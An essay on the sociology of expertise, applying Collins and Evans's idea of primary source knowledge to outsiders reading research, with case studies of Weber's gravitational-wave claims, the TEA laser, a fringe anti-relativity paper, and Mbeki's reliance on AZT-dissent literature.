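# Primary source knowledge: how reading AI research from outside the field misleads

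## Kinds of expertise and what reading alone can give

Primary source knowledge, a term from the sociology of science, is what a person learns by reading a field's research papers without taking part in its community. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, set out the idea in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, and Collins has since defended it with cases from physics and medicine. When the book came out, Collins had spent about thirty-five years studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in spacetime produced by events such as the collision of two stars. Journalists, commentators and policymakers now read AI research papers directly, so if the argument about outsiders reading physics is right, it applies to them too.

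A reader from outside physics may know enough mathematics to follow a physics paper's derivations, look up every unfamiliar term, and come away with a correct account of its claims and arguments. She may still have no idea whether anyone in the field believes the result. Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, argue that she lacks social knowledge. When specialists dispute a result, informal judgements about its credibility often lead them to one conclusion rather than another, and those judgements rarely reach print. An outsider will see little more of them than an occasional series of comments and replies in a journal.

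### The table of expertises

Collins and Evans sort the ways of knowing about a subject into what they call the Periodic Table of Expertises. Much of the table covers abilities nearly everyone has, such as speaking a native language, or ways of judging experts. One row covers specialist subjects, ordered from the least knowledge to the most.

Beer-mat knowledge is the lowest level. It consists of facts that fit on a coaster and help in a pub quiz. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, gives the example that a person can know the rule for how a bishop moves and still not be a chess player.

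Popular understanding comes from serious journalism and popular books. Someone who has read a good popular book on gravitational waves can explain to a friend what the waves are and why a detector needs to be so sensitive. According to the same notes, this level of understanding suits only settled science. Where specialists are still arguing, a simplified account has to leave out most of the dispute.

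Primary source knowledge is the next step up, and it takes real work. For example, a reader might get through the physicist Joseph Weber's 1996 paper reporting evidence of gravitational waves and find it impressive, not knowing that about twenty years earlier most specialists had stopped believing Weber's detections.

Interactional expertise is fluency in a specialty's spoken language without the ability to do its research. Collins, who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, is his own example. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of the book, describes a test that he and Evans proposed. A specialist questions several physicists and a sociologist, and the sociologist counts as fluent if the specialist can't identify them from the answers. The rules forbid mathematical problems. The reviewer thought this was a big concession and checked with an experimental gravitational-wave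 physicist, who confirmed that mathematics was central to the job.

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the research. A physicist who builds a detector and analyses its output has it. The border with interactional expertise is unclear, because peer reviewers and committee members mostly talk and read, yet they plainly affect what a science produces. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, admit that they have not resolved such cases, and suspect that resolving them would make no practical difference.

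The difference between primary source knowledge and interactional expertise matters a great deal, and Collins calls it a gulf in *Rejecting knowledge claims*. Any educated adult can use general abilities to progress from the facts on a beer mat to research papers by reading more and harder material. But reading alone doesn't give anyone interactional expertise, which depends on the specialists' oral culture and tacit knowledge. Collins and Weinel write in *Transmuted Expertise* (2011) that the only known way to acquire tacit knowledge is sustained social contact with people who have it.

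### Tacit knowledge and the laser

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and in some cases cannot. Collins came to it by studying the TEA laser (transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser), which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970 and which ran at a higher gas pressure than anyone else had managed. The next year he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The laser was a convenient subject because a working one had a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody could argue about whether a given copy worked.

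Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one reason some attempts to build the laser failed. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. A builder working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. That long lead had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current), so the laser would not fire. Builders who had visited a successful laboratory copied the awkward metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they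 sit, and nobody had thought to write that down.

However, some of what the papers lacked had been left out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough to prove the work had been done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Collins also did not rule out success from print alone. By 1974 a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was following it, although its members began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

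Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, later separated five things that scientists pass on in person:

- concealed knowledge, which they hold back or have no room to print;
- mismatched salience, where the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask;
- ostensive knowledge, which someone has to point at;
- unrecognised knowledge, a habit that matters although neither party has noticed it;
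- uncognizable knowledge, like the ability to form a sentence in one's own language, which people exercise without knowing how.

Most of these could be written down once somebody noticed the gap. Only the last is fundamentally hard to write down, and Collins grants that philosophers dispute even that. The short lead looks like a case of mismatched salience or unrecognised knowledge, and it is now described in a published interview.

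Another episode from the laser study is closer to the problem of reading papers. One laboratory supplied others with equations for the shape of the electrodes, and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the machining impossible. A second British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The learners had the specification but didn't know how strictly they needed to follow it.

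### Knowing what to believe

Building a laser is a skill, but the puzzle at the start was about belief. Even if people can't learn from print how to build something, they may still be able to learn from it whom to trust. The sapphire study in Collins's 2000 paper helps to connect the two.

A team at Moscow State University had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire has an extremely high quality factor, a measure of how slowly a material's vibrations die away. The Moscow figures went up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the claim. In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian result anyway, within days, because they saw how carefully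 the Russians worked. They kept believing it through months of failure, even after their visitor told them that the crystal he had left behind was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, when he was back in Glasgow, they measured a value above 100 million.

Western readers had had the published numbers for two decades, but they were persuaded only after a week in the same room. This is only one case, and the trust turned out to be well placed. A careful, likeable colleague who was wrong could presumably have inspired the same confidence.

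Collins and Weinel call the general ability domain-specific discrimination, a specialist's sense of which papers and people in the field are credible. Collins, Evans and Weinel describe it as turning social judgements about fellow scientists into technical ones. They list criteria that gravitational-wave physicists used to judge one another, including experience of working with someone, a history of failures, inside information, style of presenting results, the prestige of someone's university, whether they worked in industry, and nationality.

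An outsider could look up several of the items on this list in a minute, but would not know how much weight specialists give them, or that specialists consider them at all. A criterion such as nationality may also be plain prejudice. Someone with domain-specific discrimination can therefore tell which claims the field will accept, but not necessarily which are true.

### Why papers feel like enough

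Collins borrows an idea from the historian of science Steven Shapin to explain why even careful readers don't notice how much is missing from a paper.

*Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) studies how Robert Boyle got people to accept the results of his air-pump experiments in the 1660s. Boyle held that an experiment established a fact only if many people had witnessed it. But air pumps were expensive and unreliable, and only a handful existed. So Boyle performed experiments in front of audiences and wrote reports detailed enough for readers to picture the scene almost as if they were present. Shapin calls this virtual witnessing. Boyle hoped that readers would repeat the experiments, but some seven years after the first trials he had heard of only one or two other pumps fit for the work. Readers could therefore be convinced of a result that they mostly had no way to reproduce.

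Collins thinks modern papers affect readers in much the same way. The impersonal style suggests objectivity, the reader seems to be watching the experiment, and the internet makes this experience available to anyone. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, relied on this kind of virtual witnessing in 1999 when he urged parliamentarians to read online about the dangers of an HIV drug. But a virtual witness sees only the experiment and misses the informal conversations in which other specialists say what they think of it. Boyle named his witnesses, and his readers knew how far to trust an Oxford professor. An outsider usually can't judge the names on a physics paper that way. Distance may even add confidence. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins remarks that scientific work looks more decisively right or wrong the further away one stands.

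### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case against relying on papers alone goes like this:

1. When specialists disagree over evidence, their informal judgements of credibility help to decide which claims the field takes seriously.
2. Papers seldom contain those judgements.
3. An outsider cannot reliably work the judgements out from the text, or from public traces such as citation counts.
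4. The only way to acquire them is immersion, meaning long social contact with specialists, above all in conversation.
5. Papers nevertheless leave careful readers feeling able to judge.

People who have only read a field's papers will sometimes be wrong about which claims its specialists take seriously, and they won't be able to tell from the text or from how well they feel they understood it.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim that may stop being true, since Collins and colleagues allow that better software might one day recover the missing judgements. Premise 4 is probably too strong. If the judgements are merely unwritten, like the length of the laser's lead, a specialist could write them down in a review or a blog post for outsiders to read. Collins partly concedes this when he suggests teaching non-experts some of the criteria experts use, for instance that signs of a controversy on the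 internet need not mean the controversy is live. The conclusion still follows if premise 4 is weakened to the claim that the reader in question has not picked up the judgements from anywhere.

The Physics World reviewer raises another objection about immersion, arguing that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who only spoke the field's language. That is plausible, but referees mostly look for faults in the work. The physicist might well find an error the sociologist would miss, and still not know that the field had lost interest in the question ten years ago.

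Readers can make two kinds of mistake about a paper. More careful reading would correct a reading error, such as crediting the paper with a finding it does not contain. A credibility error is a mistake about how seriously specialists take the paper, and rereading will not correct it. The argument above concerns only credibility errors, but an outsider who gets a paper wrong may have made either kind.

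The argument leaves open whether the specialists are right. Collins and his co-authors say they are discussing credibility within a community, not the truth of the claims, and Collins is certain that experts who judge papers in this way will sometimes reject a correct one. His own laser is an example. The Canadian team that built the first one had been told, in speech and in writing, that the principle could not possibly work, and a journal rejected their first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. An outsider who had asked specialists beforehand might have learned exactly what they thought and still been wrong about the laser.

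Collins still cares about credibility because politicians have to act before scientists have finished arguing, as Collins and Evans (2002) point out in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. He thinks the current consensus is the best technical advice available in that time. A reader could accept all five premises without accepting this further claim. A reader could also learn what the specialists think and disagree with them. The credibility error is being wrong about whether the specialists have reached agreement.

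## How physicists decide which papers to ignore

The reasons why specialists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper go back to the detectors he built in the 1960s.

### Weber's detectors

Weber's instrument was a large aluminium bar at room temperature. A passing gravitational wave should make such a bar ring faintly, but heat does too, so a single pulse from one bar is not evidence of a wave. Weber ran two bars a long way apart and counted the moments when both produced a pulse above some threshold. A few of these coincidences were bound to happen by chance. An experimenter can estimate how many by shifting one record in time against the other and counting again, since any coincidences found after the shift must be chance. A clear excess in the unshifted records suggests that something shook both bars at once.

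Weber reported an excess in 1969 and again over the next few years. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics at the University of Colorado, reviews the evidence in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017), a reprint of his 2010 journal article. Weber's detections came about a thousand times more often than calculations from general relativity allowed. They also seemed to peak every 24 hours, when the detector pointed towards the centre of the galaxy. Franklin and Collins report in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016) that James Levine, who worked on one of the attempts to repeat the experiment, later recalled that this pattern did most to persuade him and others to try. In hindsight that was odd, because the Earth does not block gravitational waves, so a real signal from the galactic centre would have peaked every twelve hours. The 24-hour pattern later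 disappeared.

Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. They exchanged data and analysis programs to check one another. They put pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them, but Weber's method of analysis could not detect such pulses. When they applied his method to their own data, they still found no waves.

Weber, meanwhile, admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. Critics suspected him of adjusting his threshold until an excess appeared. Levine and Richard Garwin, a physicist who became Weber's most outspoken critic, used a computer simulation to show that trying enough thresholds on the same data could produce a signal from noise.

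By about 1975 most physicists had dismissed Weber's claims, but Weber never accepted their conclusion. Collins wrote in the LIGO Newsletter (1999) about driving to Irvine, California, to see him nearly twenty years later. Weber talked for most of the day about new theories and findings, and he still had a small group of supporters.

### The later papers

In 1976 Weber and his collaborators answered the charge about thresholds. They showed that the excess stayed above three standard deviations as they moved the threshold enough to change the number of accidental coincidences sixteen-fold. Nobody replied. Franklin thinks other physicists regarded the matter as a waste of time, and adds that they could hardly have checked the claim without reanalysing Weber's data. By Franklin's count in Nautilus, other papers cited Weber's 1970 article 149 times and the 1976 defence 14 times, and three of those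 14 citations were by Weber himself.

A paper from 1989 got a very different reception. It concerned supernova 1987A, a star that astronomers had seen explode two years earlier. One bar detector in Rome and another in Maryland had produced signals at the same moment, at roughly the time when a detector under Mont Blanc registered neutrinos (particles that pass through almost everything) from the explosion. The more advanced wave detectors were all switched off. According to accepted theory, bars this insensitive could have responded only if the star had turned 2,400 times the mass of the Sun entirely into gravitational waves, which is many times the mass of any known star. The paper gave this figure, called it abnormal, and offered no interpretation.

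*Physical Review* rejected the paper, which then appeared in the Italian journal *Il Nuovo Cimento*. According to Collins and colleagues, *Physical Review* later published a critique of it and refused to print the authors' response. This was a lot of attention for a result that very few physicists believed. The reason seems to be that American physicists were then fighting to fund LIGO (the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory), a far larger and more expensive kind of detector, and a claim that cheap bars could already detect the waves threatened it. Collins (1999), in *Tantalus and the Aliens*, found that prominent scientists attacked Weber's positive papers in prestigious journals between about 1985 and 1995, partly because of LIGO, and ignored the papers he published before and after.

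At least some critics of the supernova paper were writing to limit its damage outside the field, though an outsider who came across the exchange would reasonably take it for a live dispute among specialists. By August 2015 the paper had 67 citations, and critics had written at least one of the citing articles only to reduce the paper's credibility.

Weber's 1996 paper with B. Radak also appeared in *Il Nuovo Cimento*. It linked pulses from his detector to gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of high-energy radiation from space. If the claim had been correct, it would have deserved a Nobel Prize. In the late 1990s Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about the paper and could not find anyone who had read it.

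Google Scholar listed eight citations of the paper in August 2015. Three were Collins's own discussions of how physicists had ignored it. One was by a journalist who had written a popular book on gravitational waves, and another was by Virginia Trimble, who was married to Weber. The other three were ordinary citations, so a few people may have read the paper after all. An outsider could not have learned much from the low count, because Collins and colleagues found that between 6 and 11 per cent of published papers in four branches of high-energy physics had no citations except by their own authors, and most of those papers are presumably just uninteresting.

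### A run for its money

Weber did get a proper hearing once more, on a different subject, neutrinos. Physicists gave his claims what Collins calls "a run for their money", examining them for a while before rejecting them.

In 1984 Weber proposed that a stiff, nearly perfect crystal could stop neutrinos far more effectively than anyone had thought. The chance that a block of material will scatter a neutrino ordinarily grows in proportion to N, the number of scattering particles in it. Weber calculated that in such a crystal it would grow with N². The difference is enormous, because N is around 10²³ for an object that fits in the hand. If he was right, a small sapphire could have replaced a detector that used 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. Weber also reported measuring the force of neutrinos on sapphire with a torsion balance, a suspended beam that twists in response to tiny pushes.

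Several theorists pointed out in print that the N² rule could hold only for neutrinos with a wavelength about as long as the crystal, and Weber's had far shorter ones. Experimenters then tested his claim. If Weber was right, the crystal should have taken up about 86 per cent of the momentum of the solar neutrinos that reached it. In 1992 two physicists averaged 22 runs and got 0.3 per cent, with an uncertainty of about the same size. A second group reported in 1994 that any force was less than one five-hundredth of Weber's value. Two more experiments, in 1995 and 2006, also found no such force.

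Weber had no credibility left on gravitational waves, but physicists still examined his neutrino work because, Franklin argues, a scientist can lose credibility on one subject and keep it on another. A referee who recommended one of the neutrino papers thought the effect seemed impossible, but considered it enough that Weber had presented data, described his apparatus and calibrated it. The effort required probably mattered too. Eric Adelberger, a leader of the 1994 experiment, told Franklin that he found Weber's work completely unconvincing but realised he could test it with a modest effort, which nobody could have done with the 1976 defence.

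Some physicists still took the idea seriously after four negative experiments. The 2006 group pointed out that the 1994 experiment had used silicon where Weber used sapphire, so its result did not bear directly on his. In 2008 a Romanian team found reasons to question all the theoretical objections and published a design for another balance.

A hypothesis predicts an observation only in combination with background assumptions, for instance that the instrument works and that silicon behaves like sapphire. If the observation fails to appear, it follows only that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false, so a determined defender of the hypothesis can always blame an assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

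Collins also describes a problem he calls the experimenters' regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the right answer, which they don't yet know. The builders of the TEA laser didn't face this problem, because anyone could see whether the beam burned things.

Physicists can calibrate a detector by checking whether it picks up an artificial signal. Weber's critics could detect artificial pulses in their bars and he could not. Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that physicists could dispute whether an electrostatic pulse acts on a bar as a gravitational wave would, and that Weber could have defended his results for longer if he had rejected the test. Franklin accepts that this question needs an answer, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*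 he calls the case atypical. In most experiments, nobody seriously doubts that the test signal is a fair substitute for the real one.

So specialists stop investigating a claim at some point, even though it is still possible to raise doubts. Collins compares trying to remove every last doubt to the punishment of Tantalus, who reached forever for fruit that moved away from him. Once specialists have considered a claim and dropped it, they treat it as no longer worth their attention. Other people can go on defending it, in papers that may contain no obvious mistake.

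### Ten physicists and one paper

Late in 2010 a physicist whom Collins calls "John Clapham" sent him an article from the journal *Progress in Physics*. LIGO looks for gravitational waves by comparing laser beams that travel down long tubes with the air pumped out. Clapham argued that LIGO could detect a wave only if the beams passed through a dielectric (an insulating material, such as glass) instead of a vacuum. If he was right, a billion-dollar international effort could never have succeeded.

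Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, and his paper had the usual equations and figures. One gravitational-wave physicist told Collins that it was professionally done.

Collins emailed the paper to a dozen scientists in the field, and ten replied. Five were very senior and held or had held prominent positions, three were leading theorists, and two were more junior but well-established analysts. He told them he wanted to know what they did with papers like this one, not whether the argument was valid. He asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it in everyday email chat. Besides the yes-or-no questions below, he asked what they knew about the journal and the author, why they would not read further, and whether they had a technical reason to think the paper flawed.

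| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Had you heard of the journal? | 2 | 8 |
| Had you heard of the author? | 1 | 9 |
| Had you heard of this paper? | 0 | 10 |
| Had you heard of related papers by him? | 1 | 9 |
| Will you study the paper further? | 0 | 10 |
| Will you ask anyone else's opinion of it? | 2 | 8 |

Clapham had posted more than fifty papers on arXiv, the server where physicists share work before peer review. But the latest forty were all in its "general physics" category, a low-status section where moderators move some submissions.

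The two physicists who knew the journal said it published papers that could not get through normal refereeing. The one who knew of Clapham said he was one of the people who think special relativity is wrong. Others searched for him online and found too little outside fringe journals to persuade them to keep reading. Four complained that the references relied heavily on Clapham's own work and a few obscure journals.

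The most common complaint was that the paper attacked relativity. Several respondents said that experiments had settled the matter long ago, or that the effects Clapham described would have shown up elsewhere. One senior theorist wrote that he had completely ignored such articles "since the mid-1990s". According to Collins, most physicists had stopped reading them decades before that.

Only one of the ten, another senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds. He had once calculated how detectors like LIGO respond to gravitational waves, and his results disagreed with Clapham's. But as Collins points out, those calculations rested on the premises Clapham was challenging.

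Lack of time explains much of this. One respondent had a folder of about 800 papers that he had downloaded but not yet read, many of which he considered good. Another thought it unlikely that Clapham had seen something everyone else had missed, and wrote that checking would have taken an enormous effort.

The study was small, with ten people and one paper. Collins says that sampling hardly matters in a community this close, because each member speaks for a shared view, and the replies were very similar. I am more worried about the reasons the ten gave, because they gave them only when asked. None of them had heard of the paper before Collins sent it, so he was asking them to justify ignoring something they would never have come across. People in that position may give different reasons from the ones they normally use to decide what to read.

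*Progress in Physics* had published a declaration complaining that referees rejected dissenting papers regardless of their contents. Collins admits that the journal's supporters could read his results as confirmation.

### Which of the signs an outsider could use

Collins sorted the replies into eight components of the physicists' judgement and asked which of them someone outside the field could use.

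Training and daily work lead physicists to read certain journals and authors and never open others. An outsider doesn't have these habits, and a search engine may well show her Clapham's paper next to one by the LIGO team.

Style comes second. One respondent thought the abstract was suspiciously insistent. An outsider might notice a strident tone but find it hard to interpret, since another physicist in the same field had praised the writing.

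The next three reasons to ignore a paper are that the physicist has never heard of the journal, the author, or this paper and others like it. An outsider hasn't heard of the good ones either, so she can't judge a paper by whether she recognises the names. She could email a physicist and ask about it.

The sixth component is a thin record of scientific accomplishment. Anyone can look up a list of publications, and more than fifty papers on arXiv might look impressive to a reader who doesn't know what the "general physics" category means there. Its meaning is easy enough to explain, but it just isn't written down, or at least not where she would look.

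The seventh sign, a closed circle of authors and citations, is the most promising for an outsider because she can count self-citations without understanding any physics. But one respondent pointed out that Collins's own article about the study cited Collins about as often as Clapham's cited Clapham. Collins explained that he had been studying the same physicists since 1972 and that his own discipline had for years considered his approach heresy, though Clapham might have had an explanation too.

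The last component is knowing which debates are over. Physicists recognised the paper as a typical attack on relativity and knew that their field had stopped debating those. Someone who reads popular science may also know that people keep trying to prove Einstein wrong, but she would first have to recognise a paper about light in a vacuum as one of those attempts, and I doubt that many would.

Collins then used himself as a test, or "litmus paper" in his words. He had begun interviewing people in this field in 1972 (Collins, 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*), so by 2010 he knew well how they talked, but he knew much less about the rest of physics. If he could not use a sign, he reasoned, people with less exposure could not use it either. The first six signs did not help him, and he found the seventh hard to turn into a rule. Only the sell-by date worked, and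 it was enough for him to guess correctly, before he sent the questionnaire, that physicists would ignore the paper.

That result supports Collins's claim that most of the signs are inaccessible to outsiders. It also suggests that a person can do without most of them if she knows which questions the field considers settled.

General training in physics did not supply that knowledge. A very experienced physicist from another field, who had read a draft of Collins's article, searched for Clapham online and reported no obvious warning signs in the top results. He thought that even an experimentalist in condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, would have seen none. This is weak evidence against the Physics World reviewer's confidence in referees from neighbouring fields, though the physicist was only looking at search results, not refereeing the paper.

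Weber's 1996 paper is a harder test than Clapham's. Every gravitational-wave physicist had heard of Weber, who founded the field. *Il Nuovo Cimento* had little prestige among them but was not a fringe journal, and arXiv's screening software did not flag the paper when Collins and his colleagues later tested it. Several of the eight signs would have made an outsider trust the paper more, but specialists' memories of the early 1970s counted against it.

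An outsider also could not have inferred from Weber's disagreement with accepted theory that physicists were ignoring his papers. Vogt (2015), in *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?*, a review of Collins's book of that name, brings up Raymond Davis, who measured far fewer neutrinos from the Sun than the standard solar model predicted. Other physicists took Davis seriously enough to challenge his result for decades, and he kept his credibility throughout and shared in the 2002 Nobel Prize. In the 1980s, both he and Weber were reporting measurements that theory could not explain.

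### What print and interviews each missed

Collins and Franklin agree that Weber had lost his credibility by the late 1970s. They have argued since the 1990s about what caused it.

Collins interviewed the scientists during the dispute and found that Weber's critics also criticised one another. Only one of the six attempts to repeat the experiment escaped criticism from other specialists. A negative result could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill, and at first the critics were careful to allow for both. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) reports that Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and that this seems to have prompted similar statements from others. In Collins's view, the verdict against Weber required both the negative results and a determined effort by a few scientists to get everyone to agree on which experiments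 were competent.

Franklin worked mainly from published papers and saw the evidence against Weber accumulate. Experimenters with slightly different equipment had all failed to find the waves, and they had checked one another's work. They could disagree about how strong a particular argument was and still agree that Weber was wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), written with Slobodan Perovic, Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement without applying a formal rule. Collins replies that he never called the critics irrational.

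Katherina Kinzel's *Pluralism in Historiography* compares the two accounts and attributes part of the difference to their sources. Franklin preferred published work because that is where scientists put the reasons they want on the permanent record. Kinzel objects that this excludes a class of relevant evidence, and that Franklin used private notebooks when he wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan. She slightly prefers Collins's account but says he relies too heavily on interviews.

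The main things Franklin's method missed were the quarrelling among the critics and the strength of their feelings. He has since talked to some of them and heard far more critical and less polite remarks about Weber than they had ever published. This is good evidence that the printed record leaves out informal judgements, especially since Franklin had less reason than any other scholar to want such evidence.

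Interviews also have gaps. Collins's most vivid account of how Weber worked comes from a critic who was repeating a widely held view and had not seen it happen. The critic said that Weber twisted all the knobs until a signal appeared and then tried one threshold after another. Collins also reported that Weber's papers of 1976 and 1977 had one citation each, not counting Weber's own. Franklin searched a few years later and found seven for the two together, none of them very positive. He suspects that the database had improved.

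The published record also raises a question about how important Garwin's attack was. The proceedings of a 1974 conference in Tel Aviv give 56 pages to a panel discussion on gravitational waves, and the physicist Anthony Tyson's discussion of Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of a page. One might expect more if the attack was decisive, but conference proceedings leave out the informal conversations where Collins would look for evidence.

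Franklin and Collins have since moved closer together. Both now accept that social processes play some part in the acceptance of any scientific result, and they argue about method and about what particular people intended. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) offers a compromise that seems right to me. The experiments alone may not have settled the dispute, but physicists also had good reasons to trust some experimenters more than others, and a person's credibility can be evidence. For example, Weber's admitted programming error bears on his reliability and is a reason to doubt his data.

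Franklin's work is a problem for the case against relying on papers. He used mostly print and easily found out that the field had rejected Weber. A 1978 review he quotes in Nautilus calls Weber's interpretation of his events erroneous. In this case specialists put their verdict in writing, and a reader who found the review would have learned it.

How easily a reader can catch a false claim depends largely on where she starts. Weber wrote in 1984 that other observers had confirmed all of the Maryland results since 1980, and he cited a group at Stanford. The Stanford physicists had claimed no detection, only an upper limit on how many waves there could be. Anyone who looked up their article would have seen this, so believing Weber here would have been a reading error. A reader who began with the 1996 paper would have had to go back about twenty years to find the refutations. She would have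 found no rebuttal of the paper itself, because the people qualified to write one had not read it.

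## How a closed dispute can look open to a reader

A reader who finds an unanswered paper can't tell whether specialists accepted it, overlooked it or had stopped listening to its author. A question that specialists settled years ago may still look disputed if there are several such papers on it.

Specialists examine a claim and most reject it, but a few qualified people keep defending it. Collins describes how these defenders lose access to mainstream journals and publish in fringe ones. The majority stops replying, because replies take time and their colleagues don't need persuading. An outsider who then searches the internet finds papers from both sides, all with references, a journal title and authors with doctorates. She can't tell from the results that specialists stopped replying to one side ten years ago.

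Doctors accept a drug when its benefits outweigh its harms, and researchers who accept it keep studying the harms. Anyone who searches for a drug's dangers will therefore find many papers, many of them by people who would prescribe it.

### Mbeki and AZT

AZT (zidovudine) is an antiretroviral drug that interferes with HIV's ability to copy itself. A woman with HIV can pass the virus to her baby during pregnancy, at birth or by breastfeeding, and a trial published in 1994 showed that AZT made this less likely. But the treatment began early in pregnancy, and many South African women first came to a clinic at 28 weeks or in labour. In February 1998 American health officials announced that a much shorter course had worked in Thailand.

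In *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that Collins and Evans supervised, Weinel (2010) reconstructs what South Africa did next. The province of Gauteng chose five hospitals for a trial programme, and the first was treating women by September. On 2 October 1998 the national and provincial health ministers refused to fund the programme, saying they could not afford it.

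A year later President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason. On 28 October 1999 he told the National Council of Provinces, parliament's second chamber, that a "large volume of scientific literature" alleged that AZT was toxic enough to endanger health. He had asked the health minister to look into it, and he urged members to read the literature on the internet so that everyone could start "from the same base of information". Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, quotes the passage and adds that another of Mbeki's claims, about pending court cases against the drug, turned out to be wrong.

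Nobody has a full list of what Mbeki had read. According to the thesis, he began around April 1999 with a newspaper exchange between Anthony Brink, a barrister who had taught himself about AZT, and the president of a society of HIV doctors. By August he had papers by Peter Duesberg, an eminent American microbiologist who believed that drugs, including AZT, caused AIDS and that HIV did not. A few days before the speech he apparently received a long review by Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos and colleagues, who argued that AZT was highly toxic and did not work.

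Mbeki later defended this review as a very long article with "millions of references" in a "very senior scientific journal". He also pointed out that the dissenters included Nobel Prize winners and members of scientific academies. Anyone can check such things without knowing the field, but in this case they were misleading.

Mike Cherry, a zoologist to whom Mbeki sent the review, found warning signs on his own. He had never heard of the journal. He searched a database, found 6,472 articles on AZT, and saw that the review had ignored almost everything from the previous five years. Cherry had no training in AIDS drugs and asked a pharmacologist and a virologist to help him assess the content.

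### What the specialists agreed on

Specialists agreed that the benefits of a short course of AZT in pregnancy outweighed the known risks. In four placebo-controlled trials, the only toxic effect more common among babies exposed to the drug was a mild anaemia that cleared up within twelve weeks. Researchers followed 234 uninfected children from one trial, about half of them exposed to AZT, for up to 5.6 years and found no adverse effects. Nobody could yet know about effects after twenty or thirty years. The American and South African regulators had licensed AZT for this use, and the World Health Organization listed it as an essential drug. Collins says that only long-term treatment had ever been controversial.

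Weinel searched several databases, asked experts, and went through the literature Brink cited, looking for peer-reviewed papers that disagreed. He found one, the Papadopulos-Eleopulos review, against hundreds of papers in favour. Even that review was mainly about long-term treatment, and it came out in November 1999, after the speech.

Brink put most weight on four other papers, all of which endorsed AZT in pregnancy. He quoted a warning in one of them that the drug might cause cancer in later life, but left out the next sentence, which said that the need to prevent a fatal disease "should outweigh the potential cancer risk". Another, by Stéphane Blanche and colleagues, covered about 1,750 mothers and their children and reported eight children with faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mbeki cited this paper in a 2000 letter and compared AZT to thalidomide. The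 paper's last paragraph recommended that doctors keep using AZT alone to protect babies.

The usual account of the case fits only some of the papers. Collins and colleagues say that the papers behind the internet controversy were out of date and written by people who had once been leaders in the field. That describes Duesberg fairly well, but the cancer and mitochondria papers were current research, and a reader who thought they opposed using AZT in pregnancy could have learned otherwise by reading to the end.

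Brink made a similar mistake about Weinel. In his reply, *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, Brink takes Weinel to mean that giving AZT to pregnant women is "incontestably safe". Weinel had written only that the benefits largely outweighed the risks. A reader who confuses these two positions sees every report of a side effect as evidence that scientists are divided.

### Weinel's test for a counterfeit controversy

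Weinel first wrote about the case in 2007. In *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* he classed Mbeki's expertise as primary source knowledge and argued that it was not enough for technical decisions. But most politicians are in Mbeki's position on most subjects, and they still need a way to tell whether a dispute is real.

Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, offers four criteria for telling a counterfeit scientific controversy from a genuine one. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer and sending out a press release. Newspapers report it, worried citizens form pressure groups, and cancer specialists deny it. The criteria are meant to explain why a government should not ban kiwi fruit in response.

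1. Conceptual continuity with science: the person making the claim must intend it to fit existing science, and to overturn only as much as the new findings require.
2. Expertise of the originator: whoever starts the controversy must have relevant expertise, gained from contact with specialists or from long practical experience.
3. Constitutive work: the claim must rest on something that counts as scientific work, such as an experiment, systematic observation or developed theory.
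4. Explicit argument: the relevant experts must still be arguing about it.

Weinel calls a controversy counterfeit if it fails any one of these. Policymakers should then ignore it, though scientists may still want to investigate the claim.

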